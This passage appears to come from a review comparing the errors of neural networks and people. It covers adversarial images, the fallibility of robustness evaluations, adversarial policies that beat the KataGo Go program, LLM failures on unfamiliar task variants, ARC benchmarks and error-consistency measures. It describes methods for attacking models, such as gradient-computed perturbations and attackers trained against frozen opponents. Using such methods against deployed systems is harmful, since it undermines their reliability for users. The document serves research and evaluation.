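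However, the comparison with people is indirect. Salvatore and colleagues sampled the images a network accepts, but for people they measured ordinary photographs rather than everything a person would recognise. People also recognise drawings, cartoons and photographs covered in faint speckle, so the human set must be wider than the set of photographs. The sampling method may also exaggerate the gap. It starts from noise that varies in every direction and stops as soon as the network is confident. If a small change to the noise is enough, the samples stay almost as varied as the noise, so the measured dimension partly reflects how close the noise already was to images the network accepts, which is what the dimension is supposed to explain.

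The three explanations are partly compatible. A network might accept too many images because it relies on faint features, and small changes to many pixels might trigger those features. Salvatore and colleagues disagree. They argue that making a network robust shrinks the whole set of images it accepts, rather than just stopping it from using certain features. Their correlation across 18 networks doesn't settle this, because the training that makes a network robust could shrink the set as a side effect.

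### Robustness in 2025 and 2026

Researchers measure a network's resistance to attack by its robust accuracy, the share of test images that it classifies correctly under every attack tried. For small colour images, they usually let the attacks change each colour value of a pixel by up to 8/255, about 3% of the range. The measured share is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, since a better attack might succeed where these failed.

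The main defence is adversarial training, in which developers generate altered images during training and teach the network to label them correctly. In the early experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues, this reduced the deeper network's error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. The network's average confidence in its remaining wrong answers was still 81.4%. Training with random noise of the same size hardly helped.

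Salvatore and colleagues tested a standard CIFAR-10 classifier in 2026. It labelled 94.8% of ordinary images correctly but had a robust accuracy of 0%. One of the most robust networks in their study reached a robust accuracy of 71%. More than a decade after the discovery of adversarial examples, such a network still fails on more than a quarter of the images in a ten-class test, although it would misclassify some of these without an attack.

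Tests of a defence can themselves be flawed. In 2024, researchers reported an attack that reduced the robust accuracy of one defence almost to zero. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, found that their program limited each round of changes relative to the previous altered image instead of the original, so the total change could reach 160/255 over 20 rounds. The researchers acknowledged the mistake. With the correct limit, Fort measured a robust accuracy above 20%, but he had helped invent the defence, called the figure preliminary and tested a stronger version of the defence than the original attack did.

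Networks can also be too stable when an image changes. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, altered images until they looked like coloured noise, choosing changes that preserved the network's original answer. The network still labelled every CIFAR-10 image correctly, with almost complete confidence. A second network, which wasn't used to choose the changes, labelled only 48.5% correctly. Adversarial training didn't prevent the effect. Borji's test on people had only five participants, so it supports the obvious gap between people and the network but can't measure it precisely. These images fit the idea that a network classifies far more images as cats than people do.

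### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

In a game, the attacker has to cause errors with legal moves rather than altered pixels. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to defeat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available player of the board game Go. KataGo uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate its chance of winning, and a search to explore how the game might continue. The attacking program practised against fixed copies of KataGo and could use KataGo's network to predict its replies. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

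The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. The researchers then blocked such passes and trained a second attacker, which lured KataGo into letting a large, ring-shaped group of its stones be captured. This attacker won all 1,048 games against the protected version without search and 95.7% when that version used 4,096 search steps per move. The researchers estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at that setting. With ten million steps per move, KataGo without the protection still lost 72% of its games.

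Even amateurs can beat the attacking program, so its wins against KataGo exploit a specific weakness. Human experts could copy its strategy without a computer's help and consistently beat several superhuman programs. The limits on time and computation that Simon described don't fully explain this error, since KataGo still made it with vastly more search.

KataGo's developer responded by adding examples of the attack to the program's training. According to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), a retrained attacker still won 65% of games against the version from December 2023. The developer then added positions from this new attack, but a further attacker won 56% against the version from May 2024, even when KataGo used 65,536 search steps per move. The lower win rates suggest that retraining made the weakness harder to exploit. Still, KataGo seems to have learned to handle particular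 shapes better than the general idea of an encircled group, since the later attackers won with rings of other shapes and sizes, all of which people can easily respond to correctly.

This is strong evidence of a non-human error, because even weak human players avoid a trap that defeats a superhuman program. Comparing the repeated losses with human play is less fair, because KataGo's weights stayed fixed during these matches, while a person who lost a large group this way would probably watch for the trap in the next game.

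### Are people immune?

When an image of a panda is altered so that a neural network classifies it as a gibbon, most people still see a panda. However, several experiments suggest that people are sensitive to some of the same patterns that mislead networks.

Elsayed and colleagues (2018) showed altered images to people very briefly and asked them to classify what they had seen. In one example Buckner describes, people often took an altered image of a cat for a dog. Brief viewing makes people more like a network that processes an image once and answers, which fits Firestone's advice to impose the machine's limits on people. But because the viewing was so brief, the result provides little evidence about how people classify such images when they can keep looking.

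Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed people images that look like nonsense but that networks confidently label as objects, and asked which label a computer would choose. People guessed the computer's label well above chance for most of the images. Zhou and Firestone suggest that networks do capture what an image looks like to people but can't distinguish what something looks like from what it is. A person who sees that a pattern of stripes resembles a school bus knows that it isn't one. The experiment therefore shows that people and networks judge resemblance similarly, but the people in it did not mistake the images for the objects they resembled.

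Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) found that subtle changes designed to mislead networks also bias people's choices between images. By contrast, Gaziv and colleagues (2024) found that changes computed from standard networks did not alter what people perceived, while small changes computed from robust networks disrupted it considerably. The two results may be compatible, because a slight tendency to find one image more cat-like than another can affect a forced choice even when nobody would call either image a cat.

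In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated images of digits that one network could not classify confidently or that two networks classified differently. They analysed 116,715 answers from 246 people. For more than half of the images, people's answers varied noticeably, and for most images at least 80% of the answers were one of the two digits the researchers had aimed for. But in one standard type of network, the network's uncertainty about an image barely predicted how much people would disagree (a correlation of 0.08). After the researchers trained the network on human answers, the correlation rose to 0.74. The images are ambiguous drawings rather than clear digits with invisible changes, so confusion about them is hardly a mistake.

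In a more direct but informal test, Fort showed a lecture audience two altered images that had fooled his defence within the usual limit of 8/255, along with a short list of possible labels. Most of the audience also took the house for a road and the sea for a mountain. Two selected images prove little about how often this happens, but they suggest that as networks become more robust, the changes that still fool them may begin to affect people too.

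### Gradients for networks but not for people

All these comparisons are unequal because an attacker can compute a network's gradient, which shows exactly how each pixel affects its answer, but nobody can compute a person's. Researchers therefore optimize images against networks and hope that they will also mislead people. Attacks transferred this way are much weaker, even between networks. In one test by Goodfellow and colleagues, altered digits fooled a network 89.4% of the time when they were computed from its own gradient, but 40.9% when they came from another network.

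The attacker in Go had a similar advantage because it could practise against a frozen opponent and inspect its likely replies. No human player has faced an opponent with that kind of access. Some tiny change to an image might reliably make a particular person mistake a panda for a gibbon, but researchers have no way of finding it.

Adversarial examples are usually tuned to the weaknesses of networks rather than people, which weakens the claim that people are immune to them in general. This difference does less to explain why people, given enough time, resist most of the changes that fool standard networks, and that resistance is the evidence for calling those errors non-human. Blur, noise and other natural distortions allow a fairer comparison because nobody has tuned them to the weaknesses of either side.

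## Experiments that change a familiar task into an unfamiliar one

Researchers can also cause errors without optimizing anything, by giving a model a rare or new version of a task it normally does well while keeping the required reasoning the same. For example, shifting each letter of a coded message back two places in the alphabet takes the same skill as shifting it back three. A solver with a general method should do about equally well on both, but one that relies on having seen many examples may fail on the rarer version. The comparison is informative only if the new version is no harder and the solver has understood the changed rule.

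### Predicting errors from the training task

Developers train language models to predict the next word of internet text. From this, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted in *Embers of Autoregression* that the models' accuracy would rise with the probability of the task, the answer and, to a lesser extent, the input. They expected this even for tasks where a fixed rule determines the answer and probability should be irrelevant.

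Their argument about answers uses Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{answer}) \times P(\text{answer})$$

Only one answer to a simple cipher fits the input, so the first factor on the right should be zero for every other answer. A model that has learned the cipher imperfectly will leave some probability on wrong answers, and the second factor can then determine which answer it favours. Suppose the correct decoding of a sentence ends in "a bridge of their owl". The model estimates the first factor as 0.9 for "owl" and 0.1 for "own", but "own" is 50 times more common in that position. The products are 0.9 × 1 and 0.1 × 50, so the model gives "own" a probability of about 85%. McCoy and colleagues claim only that models should behave as if they calculated these two factors, not that they do.

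They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. One was decoding shift ciphers, in which every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Three of the 25 possible shifts are common in text from the internet. A shift of 1 is a natural first example, Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and online forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers. The prompt gave the shift and an example. GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and about 51% with a shift of 13, but less than 3% with any other shift, including 2% with a shift of 2.

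The amount of counting can't explain these results, because a shift of 2 lies between shifts of 1 and 3. Poor spelling can't explain them either, since both models correctly spelled more than 99% of 1,000 single-token words. Frequency doesn't fully explain them. A shift of 13 was by far the most common in the public collection of web text that the researchers examined, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. The researchers suspect that GPT-4's training text contained a different mix of documents.

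Other pairs of tasks gave similar results:

| Task | Common version | GPT-4's accuracy | Rare version | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form a word from a list | First letter of each word | 76% | Second letter of each word | 3% |
| Calculate a formula | 9/5 *x* + 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 33% | 7/5 *x* + 31 | 0% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse alphabetical order | 32% |

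Sorting numbers provided a useful check. Ascending and descending order are both common in text, and GPT-4 scored 82% and 80%.

Accuracy also depended on how probable the correct answer was. With a shift of 13, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 51% for ordinary sentences to 13% for scrambled ones. When it had to reverse a list of words, accuracy fell from 97% to 53%. An example in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) shows how such errors can arise. A model had to decode "udnler coptzh" with a shift of 3. The correct answer was "rakibo zlmqwe", but the model answered "ranker zlmqwe", replacing the first nonsense word with a real one.

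### From wrong answers to extra work

Reasoning models handle rare versions much better. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests with OpenAI's o1-preview. On the original problems, o1 did about as well on rare versions as on common ones, but its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

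High scores can hide a difference between versions, so the researchers also made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with *i*, o1 was substantially better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse alphabetical order. It also decoded messages with a shift of 13 more accurately than those with a shift of 12, unless the answers were highly probable sentences.

Sometimes o1 used far more tokens on the unfamiliar version of a task but was almost as accurate. When it formed words from second letters instead of first letters, for example, its accuracy was 99.9% instead of 100%. People also tend to slow down on an unfamiliar version of a task before they start to get it wrong. In this respect o1 looks more human than GPT-4, though McCoy and colleagues did not test people on any of these tasks.

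### Arithmetic in base 9 and a rearranged alphabet

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed the rules of eleven familiar tasks to create what they called counterfactual tasks. One task was to add two-digit numbers in a base other than 10. In base 9, 27 + 35 is 63 rather than 62, because 7 + 5 makes one nine and three units. Other tasks were to evaluate programs in a version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0, and to judge chess openings after the knights and bishops had swapped places.

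A model might fail because it ignored the new rule, so Wu and colleagues used separate, easier questions to check whether it was following the rule. For arithmetic, they asked which number comes next in the new base. GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 did better than chance on most of the changed tasks, but consistently and substantially worse than on the originals. The researchers concluded that the models had some general ability but also relied on procedures that worked only under the usual rules.

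Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell included people in a similar test in 2024. They used letter-string analogies, such as "if *abcd* changes to *abce*, what does *ijkl* change to?" The answer is *ijkm*, because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. The researchers then supplied a rearranged alphabet. If *e* and *m* swap places, *abcd* changes to *abcm* and *ijkl* to *ijke*. People's accuracy remained high with the new alphabets, but the GPT models' accuracy fell sharply.

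Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu, who had earlier reported that GPT-3 matched or outperformed people on such analogies, disputed the interpretation, arguing that finding the next letter in a scrambled alphabet requires keeping track of positions in a list, which language models did poorly for reasons unrelated to analogy. When GPT-4 could write and run code, it solved the problems about as well as people did. The errors are therefore weaker evidence that the models can't see analogies, but they still differ from human errors, because people solved the problems without code.

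### Riddles without a trick

A task's familiar form can mislead a model even when the task has been made easier. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) removed the trick from 30 riddles. In one of the original riddles, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, because Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, because Monday comes three days after Friday.

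The researchers gave both versions to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and to 100 adults:

| Solver | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 84.9% | 50.7% | 67.9% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | 65.8% |

People and models were almost equally accurate overall, but people did worse on the genuine riddles and models did worse on the altered ones. All nine models were less accurate on the altered riddles, though Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell the least. In 90.8% of their errors on altered riddles, the models answered as if the trick were still there. People's errors on genuine riddles came mostly (57.6%) from taking the riddle literally.

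People had the advantage of no time limit, while the models ran without their thinking modes and had to give a single answer with a one-sentence explanation. Extra reasoning might have corrected many of the models' errors. Fascendini and colleagues also consider the objection that expecting a trick is rational, since nearly all texts that look like riddles contain one. They reply that the models still failed to check whether the particular question needed a trick. Both points can be true, because a rational expectation can still lead to an error that a brief check would have prevented.

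### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Researchers at Apple made familiar puzzles unfamiliar by enlarging them. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *N* disks, the shortest solution takes

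$$2^N - 1$$

moves, so 3 disks need 7 moves, 10 need 1,023 and 15 need 32,767.

The models solved small puzzles, but their accuracy collapsed to zero beyond a certain size. As the puzzles approached that size, the models began to use fewer reasoning tokens, even though they had not reached their token limit. Giving them the algorithm didn't help. The researchers interpreted these results as evidence of a limit on the models' ability to reason and carry out exact steps.

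Critics objected that the required answers were too long. At ten tokens per move, a full Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks takes about 330,000 tokens, more than the models could write. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) instead asked several models for a short program that would print the solution. They wrote it with very high accuracy, using fewer than 5,000 tokens. The test was preliminary, and the models might have reproduced the program from memory, since it is a standard textbook exercise. But the test does show that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, because each move follows from a simple rule.

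Small error rates also compound over many moves, as they do over the steps of a long addition. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time will complete a 10-disk puzzle only about 36% of the time if its errors are independent. A steep fall in accuracy therefore doesn't show that the model has the wrong method.

The tests also included impossible puzzles. In River Crossing, pairs of people must cross a river, and no one may be left with someone else's partner unless their own partner is also there. This can't be done with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. The Apple researchers replied that accuracy had already collapsed on smaller, solvable puzzles. They also tried supplying the algorithm for Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle with shorter solutions, and again found no meaningful improvement.

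*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) partly supported both sides. When models worked through the Tower of Hanoi in stages, which removed the need for one very long answer, they still ran into trouble at around eight disks. Once the researchers used only solvable versions of River Crossing, models solved puzzles with more than 100 pairs. These are easier than they sound, because more than five pairs need a boat that holds at least four, and one pair can then ferry the others across one pair at a time.

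None of these studies tested people. Following a simple procedure hundreds of times without a slip is hard for people too, so the failure to benefit from a supplied algorithm is less strange than it looks. The puzzles are therefore better evidence about long, exact execution than about unfamiliar tasks.

### ARC-AGI-3 and what a model can carry forward

ARC-AGI-3 tests unfamiliarity more directly. It consists of turn-based grid games without instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win. The report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the aim as building environments that nobody has seen before and that are easy for people but hard for AI. The score depends on how many levels a player completes and how many actions this takes compared with a human baseline.

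People have solved every ARC-AGI-3 environment, though not every person solved them all. The human baseline comes from about 500 members of the public, whom the organisers did not select for puzzle skill. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official game logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

When ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, released it in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for several levels of reasoning effort, including these:

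| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The standard harness is the same for every developer's models. The model can carry forward notes it writes, but OpenAI found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history grew too long. The other harness keeps the reasoning and compresses a long history.

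The gap between the two shows that much of Astra's remaining difficulty on the standard harness came from losing what it had already worked out. Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort and its own context management than with maximum effort on the standard harness, so thinking more on each turn couldn't make up for losing its reasoning from earlier turns. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move and had only brief notes would probably struggle too, so the standard harness imposes a limit that the human testers did not face.

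Better memory alone doesn't explain the progress since March. OpenAI reported in July that the same two features raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to only 38.3% on the public games. Astra scored higher than that even on the standard harness, although on a different set of games. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's official score of 7.8% exaggerates the improvement, because the scores come from different harnesses.

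Astra also did not succeed simply by trying everything. In *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025) used a systematic search program that learned nothing. It solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels in an early preview, far more than language models did then. But such methods need many actions, whereas Astra, with its own context management and maximum effort, used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI.

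The games have fixed rules and definite goals, so the result doesn't show that Astra can adapt to any new situation. It does mean that the models' near-total failure in March 2026, on tasks people could already do, was not a permanent feature of neural networks.

### Familiarity and human reasoning

People also reason worse about unfamiliar material. In the selection task that Peter Wason devised in the 1960s, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. To test the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on the back, someone must turn over A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number breaks the rule. Usually about one person in ten gets this right. In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox used a rule about the legal drinking age instead, and about three quarters of their participants correctly chose the cards for the beer drinker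 and the underage person.

In 2024, Andrew Lampinen, Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues compared such content effects in people and language models, using the selection task, logical syllogisms and simple inferences. Both people and models were more accurate when the logical conclusion was also believable. On syllogisms, for instance, both tended to accept believable conclusions that did not follow from the premises. On the selection task, however, the larger models did much better than people and made different errors.

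As with anchoring, the models may have picked up this pattern from human writing. Jake Russin, a researcher quoted in The Brown Daily Herald's *LLM reasoning has striking similarities with human cognition, Brown researchers find* (2026), says this possibility makes it hard to tell whether models are imitating people or following principles that both share.

More reasoning doesn't reliably remove the effect of content. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested models on complex sentences with plausible or implausible meanings. On easier questions about one group of complex sentences, Claude's thinking mode raised accuracy by 48.9 percentage points for implausible sentences and 13.7 for plausible ones. But Gemini and DeepSeek gained more on plausible sentences.

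People can also get stuck in a familiar procedure. In 1942 Abraham Luchins asked people to measure amounts of water with three jars. To get 100 units from jars that held 21, 127 and 3, they could fill the largest, then pour from it to fill the first jar once and the third twice (127 − 21 − 3 − 3). After several problems of this kind, many people failed to get 25 units from jars that held 28, 76 and 3, although 28 − 3 is enough. Like these people, models that look for tricks in altered riddles apply a method that has worked before without checking whether the new problem calls for it.

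Sensitivity to familiarity and believable content therefore has a human counterpart. It is harder to find one for GPT-4's results on ciphers. Someone who can shift letters by one place and by three can use the same procedure to shift them by two, and would have little reason to fail almost every time. McCoy and colleagues expect people to transfer such a procedure better than models do, but still to make some of the same mistakes, such as reading "owl" as "own". The altered riddles and rearranged alphabets are better evidence of a non-human pattern because researchers also gave those problems to people.

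### Identifying familiar tasks when training data are secret

Developers of leading models rarely publish their training data, so researchers usually can't look up whether a task was in it. McCoy and colleagues used public collections of web text as a substitute. In one collection, a shift of 13 was about 60 times more common than a shift of 2. These counts are useful for large differences in frequency but can mislead about small ones, because a developer may have trained the model on a different mix of texts.

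Fascendini and colleagues tested memory directly by giving each model the first 40% of a riddle and asking it to continue word for word. The models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly, and those that reproduced more also solved more of the unaltered riddles. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely to solve the altered version. General ability can't easily explain this difference, because it should help with both versions. The test can miss familiar riddles, since a model may have learned a riddle's solution without being able to recite its text.

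Another approach is to create tasks that are almost certainly new. *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (2025) generated language tasks at random, and the language models it tested did worse than simple statistical models. But random tasks may be equally strange to people, so failing at them isn't necessarily a non-human error.

ARC-AGI-3 addresses this problem by testing new games on people first. It also keeps some games off the public site, which makes it harder for a model to memorize their solutions. But anyone can play the 25 public games, and a developer could train a model on many similar ones, so a game can be new to a model that has already trained on games of the same kind.

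## Direct comparisons of human and machine errors on the same items

Most experiments on distractors, tokens and unfamiliar tasks tested only models, so comparisons with people rely on separate studies or intuition. In a direct comparison, researchers give people and models the same items and record every answer. They can then check whether both fail on the same items and, when both fail, whether they give the same wrong answers. In the available studies, people and models mostly fail on different items, but some models' wrong answers look much like human ones.

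### Measuring error consistency

Accuracy shows how many items a solver gets wrong but not which ones. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) therefore measures error consistency with Cohen's kappa, which social scientists use to measure how well two raters agree.

Two solvers agree on an item, in this sense, if both get it right or both get it wrong. If their accuracies are *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> and their errors are unrelated, the share of items on which they agree by chance is

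$$c_{exp} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Kappa compares this with the agreement that researchers actually observe, *c<sub>obs</sub>*:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}$$

Suppose that two solvers each answer 80% of items correctly. By chance, they agree on 68% of them (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they actually agree on 74%, kappa is (0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.19. For 100 items, the possibilities look like this:

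| | Both right | Both wrong | Only one right | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated errors | 64 | 4 | 32 | 0 |
| The example | 67 | 7 | 26 | 0.19 |
| Identical errors | 80 | 20 | 0 | 1 |

The solvers in the example share seven errors, three more than chance predicts. They could have shared up to 16 more than chance predicts, so kappa is again 3/16, or about 0.19. A negative kappa means that the solvers tend to fail on different items.

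Kappa can't reach 1 if the solvers differ in accuracy. In one experiment that Geirhos and colleagues analysed, people recognised 75% of silhouettes on average and networks recognised 54%. Even if a network with that accuracy missed every silhouette that an average person missed, kappa would be only 0.56. Two people with similar accuracy can therefore reach a higher kappa than a person and a less accurate network.

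Easy tests cause a different problem, because they produce too few errors to compare. If two solvers each miss two images out of 100, kappa is −0.02 when they miss different images but 0.49 when they share one miss. Researchers therefore prefer images hard enough to cause many errors.

A high kappa doesn't prove that two solvers work the same way. Two sorting programs can follow different procedures and still produce identical lists. A kappa near zero is stronger evidence that two solvers work differently, because solvers that use the same method should fail on the same items unless most of their errors are random.

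### People and networks looking at distorted images

Geirhos and colleagues compared people with sixteen standard image-recognition networks. The participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories, such as car or dog. One set of images combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. On these images, typical values of kappa were as follows:

| Pair | Kappa |
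|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| A person and AlexNet, a network from 2012 | 0.080 |
| A person and ResNet-50, a common later design | 0.068 |
| A person and CORnet-S, modelled on the primate visual system | 0.066 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

The networks' errors overlapped far more with one another than with people's. CORnet-S had predicted activity in primates' brains better than other networks, but its errors were almost the same as those of an ordinary network.

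Images whose texture conflicts with their shape exaggerate the difference between people and networks, because networks tend to rely on texture where people rely on shape. But agreement was also close to chance for line drawings, which have no misleading texture, though it was higher for silhouettes. Compared with less accurate networks, more accurate ones agreed with people more on silhouettes, less on ordinary photographs, and no more on line drawings or images with conflicting textures.

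Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, extended the comparison to newer networks and many kinds of distortion, including blur, noise and low contrast. The strength of one distortion is hard to compare with that of another, so they measured how much each made the task harder for people:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{l}_{distorted} - \bar{l}_{undistorted}}{s_{undistorted}}$$

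Here each *l̄* is people's average accuracy on a logit scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%, and *s* is the standard deviation for undistorted images. If accuracy falls from 95% to 80% (2.94 to 1.39 in logits) and *s* is 0.5, the score is −3.1. Two distortions with this score are about equally hard for people, even if they look very different.

The researchers used these scores to sort the images into four difficulty levels. They left the hardest level out of the comparison with models because people were only guessing there. At the moderate and hard levels, they measured error consistency and misclassification agreement, which is how often two solvers choose the same label when both are wrong.

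People agreed more with one another than with almost any model on which images they misclassified. People and models differed less in which wrong label they chose. On moderately distorted images, several models agreed with people on the wrong label about as often as people agreed with each other. Some distortions seem to make an object look like a particular other object, which misleads both people and networks.

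The two measures can also give different results when people are compared with each other. At very low contrast, participants largely agreed on which images they couldn't recognise but rarely chose the same wrong label. A researcher's conclusion about the same images could therefore depend on which measure they used.

Models trained on both images and text, such as CLIP, made the most human-like errors overall. Convolutional networks, which build up an image from small patches, made more human-like errors than vision transformers on moderately distorted images but less human-like errors on severely distorted ones. Vision transformers were often more accurate on clear images, so higher accuracy again did not guarantee more human-like errors.

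Only four people saw each version of each distortion. Differences in accuracy between people and models could explain part of the gap in error consistency. The models were image classifiers and fairly small image–text models rather than current chatbots.

In *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI*, Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026) asked nine models from 2017 to 2025 to describe 200 images, half of them film scenes with complicated social situations. They compared each model's description with the one that people voted the best of 20 human descriptions. The older models did worse on the film scenes than the lowest-ranked people. The newer ones, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, came close to the highest-ranked people and rarely missed, misidentified or invented objects.

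The one remaining difference was that the newer models sometimes relied on different parts of an image than people did. Murlidaran and Eckstein tested this by covering a third of each image at a time to see which part mattered most to the description. They count this difference as an error, but a model can describe a scene correctly from different evidence. The measure is also noisy, because each comparison rests on just three covered regions. Their result suggests that obvious errors in describing scenes have mostly disappeared, but it can't show whether the remaining errors occur on the same images as people's.

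### Rebuilding wrong answers as programs

A wrong label reveals little about how a person or model chose it. The puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 allow a more detailed comparison of errors. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver then applies the rule to a new grid and draws the result, so a wrong answer can contain clues to the rule the solver used.

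LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, used answers that more than 1,700 people gave to 800 such puzzles. After removing likely slips of the mouse, blank answers and simple copies of a grid, they had 7,402 wrong attempts by 1,387 people.

For each wrong answer, the researchers began with a short program that carries out the correct rule. They had a language model, usually a version of Gemini, suggest changes to a few lines that might produce the wrong answer. They then ran each altered program and kept it only if its output matched the wrong answer, allowing up to two mismatched cells in larger grids. With 15 suggestions per answer, they found at least one matching program for 49.1% of the human errors.

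In one puzzle, the correct rule is to colour the least common shape red and all the others blue. The most frequent wrong answer matched a program that coloured the rightmost shape red. This rule works for the first two examples but not for the third.

The rebuilt programs were usually simpler than the correct ones, partly because the method could replace lines and remove unused ones but could not lengthen a program. LeGris and colleagues therefore applied the same method to correct answers as a control. On the 400 puzzles with human-written programs, the programs for wrong answers were 19.1% shorter than the originals, compared with 5.2% for correct answers.

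Programs that reproduced only some of the examples accounted for 20.9% of the rebuilt human errors. Another 1.7% came from programs that reproduced every example but gave an answer for the new grid that differed from the answer key. The rules behind those answers were arguably just as valid as the intended ones.

Of the rules that fit only some of the examples in the same 400 puzzles, 41% fit the first one or more examples, while 17% fit the last. People may check a rule against the examples in order and stop early, which would be a form of satisficing. But puzzle designers may also tend to put simpler examples first.

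LeGris and colleagues then gave those 400 puzzles to two open reasoning models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B. They ran the second at three levels of reasoning effort, which made four configurations, and collected ten answers per puzzle from each. On a first attempt, people solved an estimated 59.9% of the puzzles. To compare errors, the researchers used the 56 puzzles on which people and every configuration had made at least one:

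| Configuration | Accuracy on all 400 puzzles | Extra shortening of error programs, compared with the control | Errors that used the wrong feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 11.9 points | 63.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 72.3% | 18.6 points | 61.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 51.0% | 23.3 points | 49.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 25.0% | 29.3 points | 42.6% |

Every configuration oversimplified, as people did, and the less accurate ones did so more. The last column shows errors in which the solver bases a choice on the wrong property, as in the example with the rightmost shape. These were also the most common human errors, at 45.2% across all the puzzles in that set. Rules that partly fit the evidence made up 20.2% of the errors at low effort and 40.0% of Qwen's, so the rules behind the better model's mistakes accounted for more of the evidence.

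The relative difficulty of the puzzles differed between people and models, however. LeGris and colleagues ranked all 400 puzzles by success rate and compared the rankings on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The correlation was only 0.30 to 0.34 between people and each configuration, but 0.49 to 0.82 between configurations. Half of the comparisons between configurations involve GPT-OSS-120B at two levels of effort, and results from the same model would be expected to be similar. Even so, the lowest correlation between configurations was clearly higher than any between people and models.

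The two findings are compatible. A person and a model can both settle for a rule that is too simple, but on different puzzles, because a feature that is obvious to a person may be hard for a model to find. In Simon's terms, they may have similar criteria for ending a search but search different sets of possibilities.

### Why some machine errors were hard to recognise

LeGris and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell human errors from machine errors using the operations that the rebuilt programs had gained or lost. They scored each classifier by its chance of rating a random machine error as more machine-like than a random human error on the same puzzle, so guessing would score 0.5. The classifiers scored 0.68 to 0.77 for GPT-OSS-120B at low and medium effort. Scores for the two configurations that were more accurate than people were 0.57 to 0.63, which was not reliably better than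 guessing.

The researchers did not test why. One likely reason is that the more accurate configurations usually found a rule close to the correct one but got a single feature wrong, as people often do. The less accurate ones made more errors that fitted no category, which may have been easier to recognise.

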